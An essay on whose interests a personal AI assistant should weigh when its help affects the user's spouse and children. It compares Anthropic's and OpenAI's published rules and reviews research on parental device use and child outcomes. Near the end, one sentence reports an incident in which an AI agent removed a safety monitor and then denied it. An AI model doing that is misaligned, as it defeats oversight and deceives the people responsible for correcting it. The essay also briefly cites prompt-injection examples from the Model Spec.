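# Whose interests a personal AI should weigh when helping its user affects the user's family

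## The user, the people who depend on the user, and an example family

A personal AI assistant is a program, today usually a large language model connected to other software, that answers one person's questions, makes plans for them and carries out some of those plans. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that plans and executes sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. The task can be small, like finding a dentist, or can affect the user's whole year, like finding a second job.

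When an assistant helps its user, the other people in the home live with the results. If a conversation with the assistant leads a mother to take a second job, her child sees less of her in the evenings, though the child had no part in the conversation. Should the assistant have counted the child's interests? If so, how heavily, and who decides? Research on assistants and third parties has mostly dealt with colleagues, customers and strangers, so a good deal of what follows involves checking whether ideas from those settings work in the home.

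### Instructions, interests and sides

The *user* is the person who talks to the assistant. A *principal* is a person or organization that the assistant acts for and whose instructions it gives weight to. The user is normally a principal, and so is a company that builds the assistant into its own app and sets rules for it.

An *absent party* is someone whom the assistant's work affects but who takes no part in the conversation. Value-sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology, has a similar category called "indirect stakeholders". *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes them as the people a system can affect without their ever interacting with it. The paper also notes that the category's size is a problem, because once an AI system is open to the public, it is hard to say who is *not* a stakeholder. A narrower term is *dependent*,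 which means an absent party whose life is tied to the user's choices, such as a child, a spouse or a frail parent. The tie need not be financial. A spouse with a good salary is still a dependent, because the user's decisions about evenings, money and where to live also shape the spouse's life. A neighbour who loses a night's sleep because of the user's guests is an absent party but not a dependent.

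These terms let us separate three things that people tend to confuse when they ask whom an assistant "works for": whose instructions it follows, whose interests it considers, and whose side it takes.

Suppose the mother's assistant writes to a shift manager about evening work, and the manager writes back asking for her medical history. The assistant has no reason to obey, because the manager is not its principal, someone whose instructions it should follow. It may still have reason not to lie to the manager, whose interests can count. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, also distinguishes principals from people whose interests merely deserve weight.

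*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies assistants that talk to a *counterparty*, a person whose interests may conflict with the principal's. In its main example, an assistant is selling a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000 and would accept $12,000. The buyer asks for the lowest price the owner would take. An assistant that simply helps whoever is speaking will answer "$12,000" and give away its principal's position. Li and Shi want the assistant to take the owner's side by keeping her secret and holding her price under pressure.

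The law of agency has a demanding version of this idea. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that loyalty requires all the benefits of an agent's actions to go to the principal, and that an agent fails in its duty if it deprives the principal of a benefit by putting its own values first. It also recommends training AI agents to be loyal except where an action would break the law. That exception does very little to protect a family, because a user can legally work every evening for a year or spend the holiday savings on a motorbike.

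Dependents also fit badly into the role of counterparty. The seller's assistant needs a firm position because the car buyer probes, flatters and threatens to walk away. A six-year-old is not negotiating with the assistant and usually doesn't know there is anything to negotiate. So how well an assistant defends its user against a pushy salesman is almost no guide to how it handles a request that would leave the user's son worse off.

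Gabriel and colleagues take a wider view, describing a relationship among four parties (the assistant, the user, the developer and society). They hold that assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal" to their users. In this scheme, the user's spouse and children fall under "society", along with everyone else who isn't the user or the developer.

### How assistants came to have one user

Assistants focus on one person because of how developers format conversations and train models on them, so nobody had to decide that assistants should ignore families. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace how this happens step by step in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*.

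In the chat format, developers label every message with a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the human, and "assistant" for the model. There is only one label for humans, so when two people talk to the same assistant, the software typically puts both people's messages under "user", with each sender's name in front.

Training builds on this format. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples to produce one good response to one combined context. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and the training process typically reduces their judgments to a single score. If an answer is very good for the man who asked but bad for his wife, a rater could mark it down on her account, but the score would blend the two effects, and the model would have no separate record of the effect on her.

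AI assistant products also tend to organise information and authority around one primary user. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "single-user assumption". One person owns the assistant's memory, connected accounts and permissions, and the assistant adapts its style and suggestions to that person's profile.

Yang and colleagues also express the assumption mathematically. A single-principal assistant, which serves only one user's goals, assigns each possible action *a* a value *u(a)* and picks the action with the highest value. Other people affect the calculation only as sources of information. If the spouse is free on Tuesdays, the assistant plans around that fact as it would around a bus timetable.

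Their alternative gives each user *i* a separate value function *Uᵢ* and a priority weight *wᵢ*, which someone outside the system sets. The assistant maximises the weighted sum Σ *wᵢUᵢ*, subject to rules about who may overrule whom and who may see what. This is an improvement for an office, where everyone has a login. But the sum includes only users, so it has no term for someone who never talks to the assistant, such as the six-year-old.

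Current models have difficulty with this even when everyone is present. Yang and colleagues tested 26 of them on tasks with several simulated users. Nearly all followed instructions less accurately when the users' requests conflicted. The accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newest models tested, fell from 94.2% to 86.8%. In a meeting-scheduling task, the best model found a time that worked for everyone in 80.1% of cases, and most models did worse when participants revealed only part of their availability. The tests used workplace scenarios and invented people, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to families. But an assistant in a household will nearly always have only partial information about everyone except its user.

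Commercial incentives push the same way. Gabriel and colleagues expect developers to lean too far towards what users like, because that makes a product succeed. They also warn that users may come before non-users, especially where the harm to others is spread thinly. In a family, the harm instead falls on one or two people. Someone in the room would easily see it, but the assistant mostly has to rely on the user's account.

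### How help for one person reaches another

There are at least five routes from the user's request to someone else's life.

- Time and attention. An assistant that fills a parent's evenings with work takes those evenings from the child. One that does the parent's paperwork may give some of them back.
- Money. Advice to change jobs, take out a loan or pay for a course alters a budget on which the whole household lives.
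- Advice about a relationship. The user describes a quarrel, the assistant responds to that description, and the spouse then deals with whatever the user decides to do.
- Messages and bookings. Li and Shi list products that already contact people for a user: Pine AI disputes bills by phone, Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses about prices, and voice agents in the Qwen app and from the phone maker Honor call to arrange restaurant tables and appointments. An assistant that accepts a Thursday shift has also cancelled whatever the family used to do on Thursdays.
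- Information about the absent person. A user who opens an inbox to an assistant also opens up everyone who ever wrote to it. Noema's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* describes how an agent may infer from old messages who knows what, who answers fastest and who is likely to comply, though none of these people agreed to it.

Advice about time, money and relationships affects the family through what the user then does. The user could have ignored the advice, and might have done the same thing without it. When the assistant sends messages, makes bookings or stores information, it affects the other person directly. This difference matters for responsibility and at least as much for evidence. A researcher can find a leaked message in a log, but would have to follow the family to learn how a year of AI-arranged evening shifts affected a child.

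### What researchers have counted so far

The review by Chen and colleagues is the broadest survey of assistants that begin with one user and end up involving others. It is a scoping review, so it maps what a field has studied without estimating the size of an effect. The team searched five collections of computer science papers for work from January 2022 to September 2026 and found 4,086 records. After removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts, they read 237 papers in full and kept 48. They found another ten through citation searches and Google Scholar, for a total of 58 studies, 38 of them from 2026.

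The team extracted 118 "risk instances" from these studies. Each is the smallest traceable case in which an assistant designed around one person came to involve another and an identifiable risk followed. Of these, 94 were supported by the study's own empirical evidence, such as an experiment or interviews, and the other 24 by argument.

In 52 of the instances (over 40%), information passes from one person to another when it shouldn't. Another 21 involve confusion over who has authority, 20 are mistakes about who is speaking or whose turn it is, and 17 are failures to coordinate a group. Only eight are what the review calls social and situational disruptions, the category closest to family life.

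Absent people make up a small share of the people in the review. In 23 of the team's 123 assignments of people to roles (18.7%), the person was involved only indirectly, in 15 cases mostly because a microphone or camera picked them up and in eight because the user's data contained information about them. The true share of absent parties, as defined above, is probably somewhat higher, because the review counts 41 recipients and conversation partners as *directly* involved, and some of them only received what an assistant had written or done for somebody else.

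Families appear even less often in the review, with households and families accounting for six of the risk instances and enterprises and other organisations for 31. Most of the review's findings about homes concern people who *share* an assistant. For instance, smart-home systems mix up different residents' preferences, and parents who share an account with their children read the children's chat histories, which leaves the children less control over their own conversations.

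Chen and colleagues warn that their counts measure what researchers have written about, not how common or severe the risks are in real use, so the counts don't show that families are rarely affected. The search method probably also helps explain why families appear so seldom in the review. Its terms included "bystander", "non-user", "third-party" and "shared account", but no word for a child, a spouse or a family. To qualify, a study also had to show another person using the assistant, or that person's information or behaviour becoming part of its operation. A boy whose father is out five nights a week on a schedule that an assistant drew up doesn't obviously meet that test. The review therefore covers messages, bookings and personal information fairly well, but seems to leave out most effects that come through time, money and advice.

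The remedies have a similar gap. Studies had built or tested a response for 32 of the 118 instances (27.1%) and only proposed one for 70 (59.3%). The review found none for the other 16 (13.6%). The tested measures that give affected people some control mostly limit what a device records, for example by cropping bystanders out of a video or filtering out their voices. One of the tested responses on the authority side is Li and Shi's own prompt instructions, which make an assistant more loyal to its principal. None of the tested responses the review describes has an assistant change its advice because of the advice's effect on someone at home.

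### A family with four possible years

An example makes it easier to compare ways of filling that gap. A parent with a spouse and one child asks an assistant to arrange a year of evening work. Neither the spouse nor the child talks to the assistant. The assistant can arrange full overtime (A), about half as much (B), or a few evenings of work and more time at home (C). It can also do nothing (D). The table gives each person's wellbeing over the year, where higher numbers are better.

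| Plan | User | Spouse | Child |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: full overtime | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| B: half the overtime | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| C: a few evenings, more time at home | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| D: the assistant does nothing | 6 | 5 | 4 |

These numbers are invented, and another family's could be very different. In a household close to eviction, for example, full overtime might be the best plan for the child too.

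The example also assumes that wellbeing is comparable between people, so that one point is the same amount of wellbeing for the parent as for the child. This is a strong assumption, and the comparison of plans depends heavily on it. Full overtime (A) gives the parent four points more than doing nothing (D), and gives the spouse and the child two points fewer each. If points are comparable, the gain and the losses cancel, and both plans add up to 15. Otherwise, one can say only that the parent does better under A and the other two do worse. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that anyone can balance such gains and losses reliably, because they involve different kinds of good and because the effects of an action play out over a long time. They also question whether weighing is always the right approach, since people have rights that even a large benefit to someone else may not override. The table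 leaves these concerns out to make the differences between methods clear.

An assistant that looks only at the user's column will choose A, the worst plan for both the spouse and the child. The child does best under C, but that is the parent's worst plan, one point below doing nothing. B has the highest total, at 18 against 17 for C. Compared with D, B leaves the child's score unchanged and raises the parent's by two points and the spouse's by one. But the child would be two points better off under C, so someone speaking only for him would still object to B.

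The parent's request doesn't determine which of A, B and C to choose either. "Arrange a year of evening work" fits A most naturally, but B and C are also years that include evening work. An assistant that follows the instruction faithfully still has to choose one or ask the parent which was meant.

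## What published rules tell assistants about people other than the user

Some AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and these partly settle what an assistant should do when a parent asks for "a year of evening work". Anthropic released its constitution for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI released the newest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The journalist Constantin (2026) mentions in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that Microsoft had published its own rulebook that September.

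Gabriel and colleagues had earlier proposed a four-party account of whom an assistant should serve (2024). They call an assistant misaligned when it *disproportionately* favours one party over another, and they list six ways this can happen. The assistant can favour its own goals over the user or society, the developer over the user or society, the user over society, or society over the user.

Full overtime (A) could disproportionately favour the user over society, and a few evenings of work (C), the parent's worst plan, could be the opposite mistake. That depends on what counts as disproportionate, and Gabriel and colleagues offer no way to measure it. The developers' documents are more specific about what the assistant should do, but not about how to measure disproportion.

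### Claude's constitution

Anthropic asks Claude to use good judgment about the interests and wellbeing of people who aren't its principals. It gives the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent their interests.

If we applied the illustration directly to the family, the assistant would be considerate towards the child but leave it to somebody else to argue for him. That is reasonable in a negotiation, where the other side is present and can argue for itself, but the child isn't present, and the person who would normally speak for him is the parent who wants the overtime. The general request for good judgment is probably a better guide here than the illustration, but it gives no indication of how much the child's interests should count.

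Anthropic also asks Claude to respect users' right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", but it is unclear whether a parent's purview includes a child's evenings.

Parents decide when a six-year-old eats, who looks after him and when he goes to bed, and a software company has no better claim to make those decisions. But parents hold this authority largely for the child's sake, unlike their authority over their own hobbies. Under Anthropic's rules, if a user wants help with something legal that is dangerous only to that user, Claude should generally lean towards respecting the choice. Working full overtime doesn't qualify, because it also burdens two other people.

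The spouse makes the question harder, because a parent who works every evening is probably also committing the spouse to being at home every evening. The couple may have agreed on this months ago, or the spouse may know nothing about it. The assistant can't tell from the request which is true, but it can ask.

Perhaps the most sensible reading is that purview determines who makes the decision, but not what the assistant should point out beforehand. On this reading, the assistant could suggest half the overtime (B), explain how full overtime would affect evenings at home, and arrange full overtime if the parent still wanted it. But Anthropic doesn't spell this out for families, and someone else could conclude from the same words that the assistant should simply book the shifts.

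The constitution's guidance on harm covers people outside the conversation as well. Anthropic asks Claude to consider, among other things:

- how likely and how severe the harm is, whether it can be reversed, and how many people it affects
- how much Claude's help adds to what the user could easily get elsewhere
- how directly Claude would contribute to the harm
- whether the people who bear the risk have consented to it

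Most of these considerations favour going ahead with full overtime. It affects only two people, the parent can drop the shifts in March if the year is going badly, and the parent could have arranged them by phone without an assistant. The two considerations against it are that the assistant would make the bookings itself and that the people who would lose out haven't consented (the child is too young to, and perhaps nobody has asked the spouse). Anthropic generally prefers judgment to formulas, so it doesn't say how to weigh these. It's hard to see them leading Claude to refuse a lawful request for extra work, though, and Claude seems more likely to ask about the spouse.

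Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does without instruction than for what a user asks it to do. An assistant that chooses full overtime in response to a vague request is therefore more responsible for the result than one whose user explicitly asked for full overtime.

None of this gives the assistant much reason to recommend C. Half the overtime leaves the child no worse off than doing nothing (D). C would be better for him, but avoiding harm doesn't require the assistant to provide that benefit. Anthropic also distinguishes between not causing harm and stepping in to prevent harms that nobody has asked Claude to address, and wants Claude to be much more restrained about stepping in.

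### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI relies more on rules than Anthropic does. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the spec's latest revision widened the gap.

OpenAI's Model Spec has changed several times in a year. OpenAI (2025) published one version on 27 October 2025 and added principles for teenagers that December. Its *Model Release Notes* list further changes on 18 August 2026, before the larger revision in October. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) explains that the teenage principles cover how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. A 14-year-old who asks ChatGPT about moving to another city therefore gets special care. If her father asks about the same move, the principles don't apply to her because she is an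 absent party, not the user.

The Spec centres on a ranking of instructions, which OpenAI calls the chain of command. Root rules come from OpenAI, and neither developers nor users can override them. System, developer and user instructions come next, in that order. Guidelines come last, and the model can set them aside when the context suggests that the user would want something else. In the 2025 version, root rules mostly concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaking the law and undermining the chain of command. A year of lawful evening shifts involves none of these, so the assistant should follow a parent's explicit request for full overtime.

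The spouse has no place in this ranking. Suppose the spouse has emailed the parent asking for no work on Thursdays, and the assistant finds the message in the parent's inbox. OpenAI gives no authority to quoted text or to what a tool retrieves, so the assistant shouldn't treat the message as an instruction. It can still use the message as information, because OpenAI tells the model to consider the likely goals and preferences of third parties, among others, when it interprets an instruction. "A year of evening work" is vague enough that the assistant could sensibly keep Thursdays free or ask about them. If the parent writes "every evening, including Thursdays", the instruction is clear, and the spouse's wish doesn't change what it means.

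The 2025 rule on side effects also helps with a vague request. Under it, the assistant should match its actions closely to the user's objective and favour approaches that disrupt the user and non-users as little as possible. Half the overtime is still a year of evening work, and it is better than full overtime for both the spouse and the child, so the rule favours B over A. C leaves the parent worse off than if the assistant had done nothing, which would be a strange way to fulfil a request for help, even though the rule might seem to favour C over B.

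OpenAI probably didn't have evenings at home in mind. Its examples of side effects include buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files and passing on sensitive data, all of which result directly from what the software does. A missed bedtime results from the shift, which the parent asked for.

Under another 2025 default, the assistant should assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for kindness and human flourishing. Most parents who ask for evening work would presumably like to keep some evenings free for their child, so this default also favours B. But it is an assumption about what the *user* wants, and it can't override the user's instructions.

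OpenAI limits what an assistant may do for the child on its own initiative. The assistant may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec, and it must not take on the job of enforcing morality. An assistant would break this rule if the parent asked for A and it booked C because it thought the child needed the time.

The assistant also can't contact the spouse to check. In OpenAI's example of a user having difficulties with a peer, the assistant may suggest ways to approach the peer but must never message that person unasked. This limit is reasonable, since few people would want an assistant reporting concerns to their husband or wife. But it means that nearly everything the assistant knows about the spouse comes from the parent or the parent's files.

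The rule about scope could probably do the most for the family in practice. Before a long task, the assistant and the user should agree on what the assistant may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. In OpenAI's example, the assistant confirms the dates, the hotel's location and a $4,000 budget before booking anything for a user's business trip to London. A parent could similarly agree to a maximum of three evenings a week. The assistant would then have to ask before accepting a fourth, even one that seemed to be in the parent's interest. The maximum protects the child only if the parent agrees to it.

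The 2025 Spec also tells the assistant to support users' ties to other people and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself. A spouse may well benefit from this guidance, but it is about users who withdraw into conversations with a chatbot and doesn't cover a parent who is out at work every evening.

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI now organises the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It made this change because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Models need that judgment when helping a user affects the user's family in ways their instructions don't cover.

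Two of the values apply to the child more directly than the ranking of instructions does. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. The child is affected, and full overtime will foreseeably take up his parent's evenings. However, OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the approach, and the chain of command still determines which instructions take priority.

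Another change weakens the family's position a little. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found that OpenAI had moved the rule on side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. He cites an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that the move makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. That seems right for the example family, because the parent could already get full overtime by asking for it.

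Mowshowitz also found that OpenAI had removed wording about kindness and about loving humanity. He considers this a mistake and objects to OpenAI describing the change as retiring style guidance. The removal matters for the family mainly when the request is vague, because an assumption of kindness would then have favoured B. The new value of care may have the same effect.

The most useful addition for families is a passage on reflection, in which OpenAI says it wants the model to consider how users might respond if they noticed consequences they had overlooked or had longer to think. Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The assistant can raise the point and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts.

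If a parent asks the assistant to book full overtime, the assistant could point out that this leaves almost no weekday evenings with the child and ask whether that is acceptable. If the parent says yes, the assistant books the shifts. The child benefits only if the parent thinks it over and cares enough to change the plan.

A spouse gets firmer protection on privacy. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's description of the purpose of root rules, which no user can switch off, now puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information. An assistant might therefore break a root rule by revealing the spouse's medical history, but it would not break one by leaving the spouse to handle the children's bedtimes alone all year.

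### How much depends on the parent's wording

For the example family, how the parent words the request matters more than which company's guidance the assistant follows. The table shows how each company's guidance seems to apply to three versions of the request. The entries are interpretations, since neither company has ruled on this case.

| The parent asks for | Claude's constitution (January 2026) | Model Spec (October 2025) | Model Spec (October 2026) |
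| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A year of evening work" | B, or a question first | B, or a question first | B, or a question first |
| "Full overtime, every evening" | A, probably after mentioning the family | A, with little reason to object | A, possibly after raising overlooked consequences |
| "Whatever is best for all of us" | B or C | B or C | B or C |

The third request includes the spouse and the child, so even an assistant that follows a strict ranking of instructions must consider them. That still doesn't settle the choice between B, which has the higher total, and C, which is better for the child, because neither company explains how to compare one family member's gain with another's loss.

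No version of the request leads to D, which would require the assistant to refuse. OpenAI's 2025 text forbids refusals that the chain of command doesn't require, and Anthropic's considerations about harm are unlikely to justify a refusal.

Worked examples could fill some of these gaps, but most of the ones in the 2025 Spec's chain-of-command chapter have fairly obvious answers. In one, a web page contains hidden instructions to forward Social Security numbers, and in another, a customer orders a car dealer's chatbot to sell a car for $1. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism of many of the new examples in the 2026 version, which he thinks don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

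In one of OpenAI's examples, someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real. OpenAI prefers an answer that keeps the magic alive, partly because the user might be a parent with a child beside them. So OpenAI expects the model to think about a child who hasn't typed anything. But the parent in that example loses nothing, whereas this parent loses two points in moving from A to B.

It is uncertain how closely current models follow these rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Constantin reports that a week before the new version came out, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. That incident concerned oversight, so it is weak evidence of how a model treats a user's family. Researchers could run a simple, more relevant test by giving a model the same request for evening work many times, mentioning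 a young child in half of the conversations, and counting how often the recommended plan changes.

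## What parents' device use does to children

An assistant can avoid foreseeable harm to a child only if its developers have a reasonable idea of what harms children. The research most relevant to parents' use of an assistant at home is about phones. *Technoference*, a blend of "technology" and "interference", is psychologists' term for a device interrupting the time family members spend together. Examples include a father reading a work message at dinner and a mother texting while her baby plays.

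Devices very often interrupt parents' time with their children. *Perceived Parental Distraction by Technology and Mental Health Among Emerging Adolescents* (Deneault, Plamondon and colleagues, 2024) cites a phone-tracking study in which parents of young infants spent about five hours a day on their smartphones and were on a device for 27% of their time with the baby. It also cites a finding that 68% of American parents of children under 17 say their phones distract them when they are with their children.

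Researchers have shown fairly convincingly that babies get upset when their mothers start texting. It is much less clear whether parents' phone use does children lasting harm, and applying the findings about phones to AI assistants takes further guesswork.

### Babies whose mothers start texting

Many of the experiments adapt a method from the 1970s called the still-face procedure. A parent plays with a baby for a few minutes, then stops responding and keeps a blank expression, then plays again. Babies usually become distressed during the blank phase. In 2018 Myruski and colleagues had mothers look at a phone instead of keeping a blank face. *The Technologically Mediated Motherhood Constellation* (Cerniglia and Cimino, 2026) reports that the infants became more upset, looked at their mothers less and tried to get their attention back. They had not fully recovered after the mothers put the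 phones away.

We can't tell from that experiment whether the phone was the problem. A baby might react the same way to a mother who is absorbed in a book or talking to a neighbour.

Rozenblatt-Perkal, Davidovitch and Gueron-Sela (2022), in *Infants' physiological and behavioral reactivity to maternal mobile phone use*, dealt with part of this problem by adding an ordinary conversation as a comparison. They randomly assigned 106 mothers and their babies, who averaged just under 12 months old, to three groups. Every session began and ended with three minutes of free play. In between, an experimenter texted questions to mothers in the first group, who had been told to reply, and came into the room to ask mothers in the second group the same questions aloud. Mothers in the third group kept playing.

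The texting mothers and the talking mothers had to deal with the same questions, so a difference between their babies should come from the phone, or from how people behave while texting, and not from distraction in general. Heart rate and visible distress rose most in the texting group. But the babies in the conversation group also had faster heart rates and showed more distress than during the play beforehand, according to the review of earlier work in *Just a second, mommy’s here* (Mikić, Bergmann and colleagues, 2025). So distraction seems to account for some of the effect, and texting makes it worse.

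One plausible reason is that a mother who is talking to a visitor keeps her head up and her baby can hear her voice, while a mother who is texting looks down and goes quiet. If that is right, filling in a paper form should cause trouble too, and some evidence suggests it does. Mikić and colleagues describe an experiment in which parents of children aged 12 to 36 months filled in a questionnaire, some on a tablet and some on paper. In both groups, parents and children interacted less well than in a group that nobody interrupted. The screen may therefore matter less than the parent's silent concentration on something else.

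Krapf-Bar, Davidovitch and colleagues (2022), in *Maternal Mobile Phone Use During Mother–Child Interactions*, used the same three conditions with 114 infants aged about 11 months. They studied joint attention, when two people attend to the same thing, as when a baby points at a toy dog and the mother looks at it and names it. Babies of texting mothers tried more often to start such a moment, but their mothers were less likely to respond, and the moments that did occur were shorter than in either of the other groups. Babies learn to communicate partly through joint attention, so this suggests how brief interruptions could add up. The experiment covered only one session, though. It also came from the same laboratory as the heart-rate study and may share participants with it, so the two probably shouldn't count as fully independent results.

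Mikić and colleagues tried to make their experiment more like life at home. They observed 52 mothers with babies aged five to six months during eight minutes of free play and eight minutes in which the mother received up to four WhatsApp messages. The mothers had to answer the messages but could divide their attention as they liked. During the texting phase, they responded to fewer of their babies' signals, and more slowly. The babies showed less positive emotion in that phase, and they showed more negative emotion only when the free play had come first.

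The mothers also adapted to their babies. Those with more upset babies spent less time on the phone and did more to keep in touch with the baby while texting. This is probably because mothers put the phone down when the baby cries, not because long phone sessions keep babies happy. Most of the research on older children has the same problem separating cause from effect, in a less obvious form.

There are several reasons not to read too much into these experiments:

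- The distress may pass quickly. In the heart-rate study, the babies' distress in the final play period was not significantly different from what it had been at the start. That conflicts with the incomplete recovery in the 2018 experiment.
- The comparison with the still face can exaggerate the effect of a phone. In *Tiny Screens, Big Impact*, infants protested more at the classic blank face than at a smartphone interruption.
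- Some kinds of device use may have little effect. Mikić and colleagues cite two experiments with breastfeeding mothers, one of whom could use their phones as they would at home while the others watched a television show on a tablet. Neither experiment found a significant drop in the quality of the mothers' care, although both were small.
- The samples are narrow. Three quarters of the mothers in the 2025 experiment had a university degree, and the researchers excluded seven babies who cried more than half the time, which could make the effect look smaller than it is.

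The six-year-old in the example family is also much older than the babies in these studies. He can ask what his father is doing, wait two minutes or go and find his mother.

### Injuries and the arrival of 3G

Researchers can't realistically assign parents at random to years of heavy phone use, so Palsson (2017), in *Smartphones and child injuries*, used the gradual expansion of the 3G network of AT&T, an American phone company. Smartphones became much more useful in a place once it had 3G, and AT&T presumably built its network without regard to how closely local parents watched their children.

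Palsson compared the change in injuries at hospitals whose area got 3G with the change over the same period at hospitals whose area didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of anything that affected all hospitals equally, such as a national trend towards more emergency visits. After 3G arrived, emergency department visits rose by 5% among children aged 0 to 5.

Visits did not rise among children aged 6 to 10. This makes the result more convincing, because if the areas with 3G had been growing faster, or their residents had become more willing to go to hospital, visits should have risen among older children too. Younger children need closer watching, so we'd expect them to be hurt more when an adult looks away. Palsson also found patterns in playground injuries, poisonings and sports injuries that fit this explanation.

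The evidence is still indirect because Palsson didn't observe any adult using a phone. The study also covers a period when smartphones were new, and parents may since have become better or worse at using one while watching a toddler. But it is the best evidence here that device use outside a laboratory can seriously harm children through a lapse in supervision that might last only seconds. Palsson found no effect for children of the age in the example family.

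### What large surveys find

Surveys cover far more families than experiments do and can include questions about problems that take months to develop. Their drawback is that parents choose how much they use their phones, and those who choose differently probably differ in other ways too.

In *Parental Technoference and Child Problematic Media Use*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined 53 studies covering 60,555 participants, whose average age was almost 14. "Problematic media use" means screen use excessive enough to disrupt a child's life, including smartphone addiction and gaming disorder. Its correlation with parental technoference was 0.296, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in technoference account statistically for about 9% of the differences in children's problematic use.

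That is a substantial correlation for this kind of research, but it could arise even if the parent's phone use had no effect on the child. Some families may just like screens more than others. A teenager who spends every evening gaming also leaves a parent with more time to scroll. Zhang and colleagues found a weaker correlation in studies that measured the parents first and the children later than in studies that measured both at once, as one would expect if part of the correlation came from shared habits or from the child's effect on the parent. The only outcome in the analysis was media use, so it doesn't show whether these children were less happy or did worse at school.

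For younger children, the main recent analysis is *Parental Technology Use in a Child's Presence*, which Toledo-Vargas and colleagues published in JAMA Pediatrics in 2025. According to the University of Wollongong, where Toledo-Vargas is a doctoral student, the associations were generally small but consistent across a range of cognitive and behavioural outcomes. Harp, who reviewed the analysis for clinicians, points out that it rests on a small number of studies, most of which don't measure how much phone use it takes to have an effect. This makes it hard to advise parents, because five minutes a day and three hours a day both count as parental technology use.

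A German survey suggests that the amount of phone use may not be the most important thing to measure. In *Maternal Smartphone Use and Regulatory Disorders of the Infant*, Berghöfer, Wrenger and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 5,954 parents of babies up to a year old in Berlin, Leipzig and Flensburg. They studied regulatory disorders, meaning marked difficulties with crying, feeding or sleeping. They had more detailed data on 972 of the mothers, all of whom had reported raised psychological or social strain.

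Among these 972, 61.5% of the babies whose mothers frequently used a phone while feeding or playing with them had a regulatory disorder, against 41.6% of the others. This 20-point gap deserves little weight, partly because only 56 mothers were frequent users. After the researchers adjusted for the mother's mental health, education, age and other factors, frequent phone use no longer predicted a baby's overall score for these difficulties, though it still predicted whether the score was above the cut-off for a disorder. The average baby in both groups scored close to the cut-off, so even a slight difference in scores can move many babies across it.

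The results for stress were more consistent. Parents who felt stressed when their baby wanted attention while they were on the phone also reported more crying and more trouble with feeding and sleep. Their babies had 37% higher odds of excessive crying (odds ratio 1.37) and, among the 972, 87% higher odds of a regulatory disorder (odds ratio 1.87). Berghöfer and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't treat phone use as harmful in itself, and that a parent's irritated reaction may matter more.

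Their data can't establish that either. A baby who cries for hours will make almost anyone tense about being interrupted. The same parent also answered the questions about phone use, stress and crying, and an exhausted parent may give gloomier answers to all three. Only about 20% of the families the researchers contacted took part.

In *Parental technoference and preschoolers’ emotional and behavioral problems*, Özcan (2026) avoided relying on a single informant. Parents of 518 Turkish children aged five and six reported interruptions by devices ("technoference"), and teachers rated the children. More technoference was still associated with more emotional and behavioural problems, through weaker self-control and weaker control of emotions, but the standardised indirect associations were tiny, between 0.035 and 0.078. Indirect associations tend to be small because they are the product of several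 links, but the result still offers some reassurance to parents who have read alarming headlines.

### Does the phone or the child come first?

The surveys are hard to interpret because a third factor may affect both the parent's phone use and the child (*confounding*), or the child's behaviour may lead the parent to use the phone (*reverse causation*).

*Maternal Avoidant and Anxious/Ambivalent Attachment and Children's Anxiety–Withdrawal* (Özcan and Oral, 2026) is a good example of possible confounding. In its survey of 608 preschoolers, mothers who were insecure in close relationships reported more technoference, and their children were more anxious and withdrawn. Özcan and Oral treat technoference as a step between the mother's insecurity and the child's anxiety. But an insecure mother might also pass on anxiety through her genes, or through her behavior when no phone is present. If her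 phone use is only a sign of her insecurity and isn't causing the child's anxiety, taking the phone away would do little for the child. A survey at a single point in time can't distinguish these possibilities.

McDaniel and Radesky did the best-known work on reverse causation. Their first study, *Technoference* (2018), used reports from 170 American families with children aged about three. Mothers' technoference was associated with more behaviour problems in the child, but fathers' was not. Because the researchers measured everything at once, they couldn't tell whether the technoference or the behaviour problems came first.

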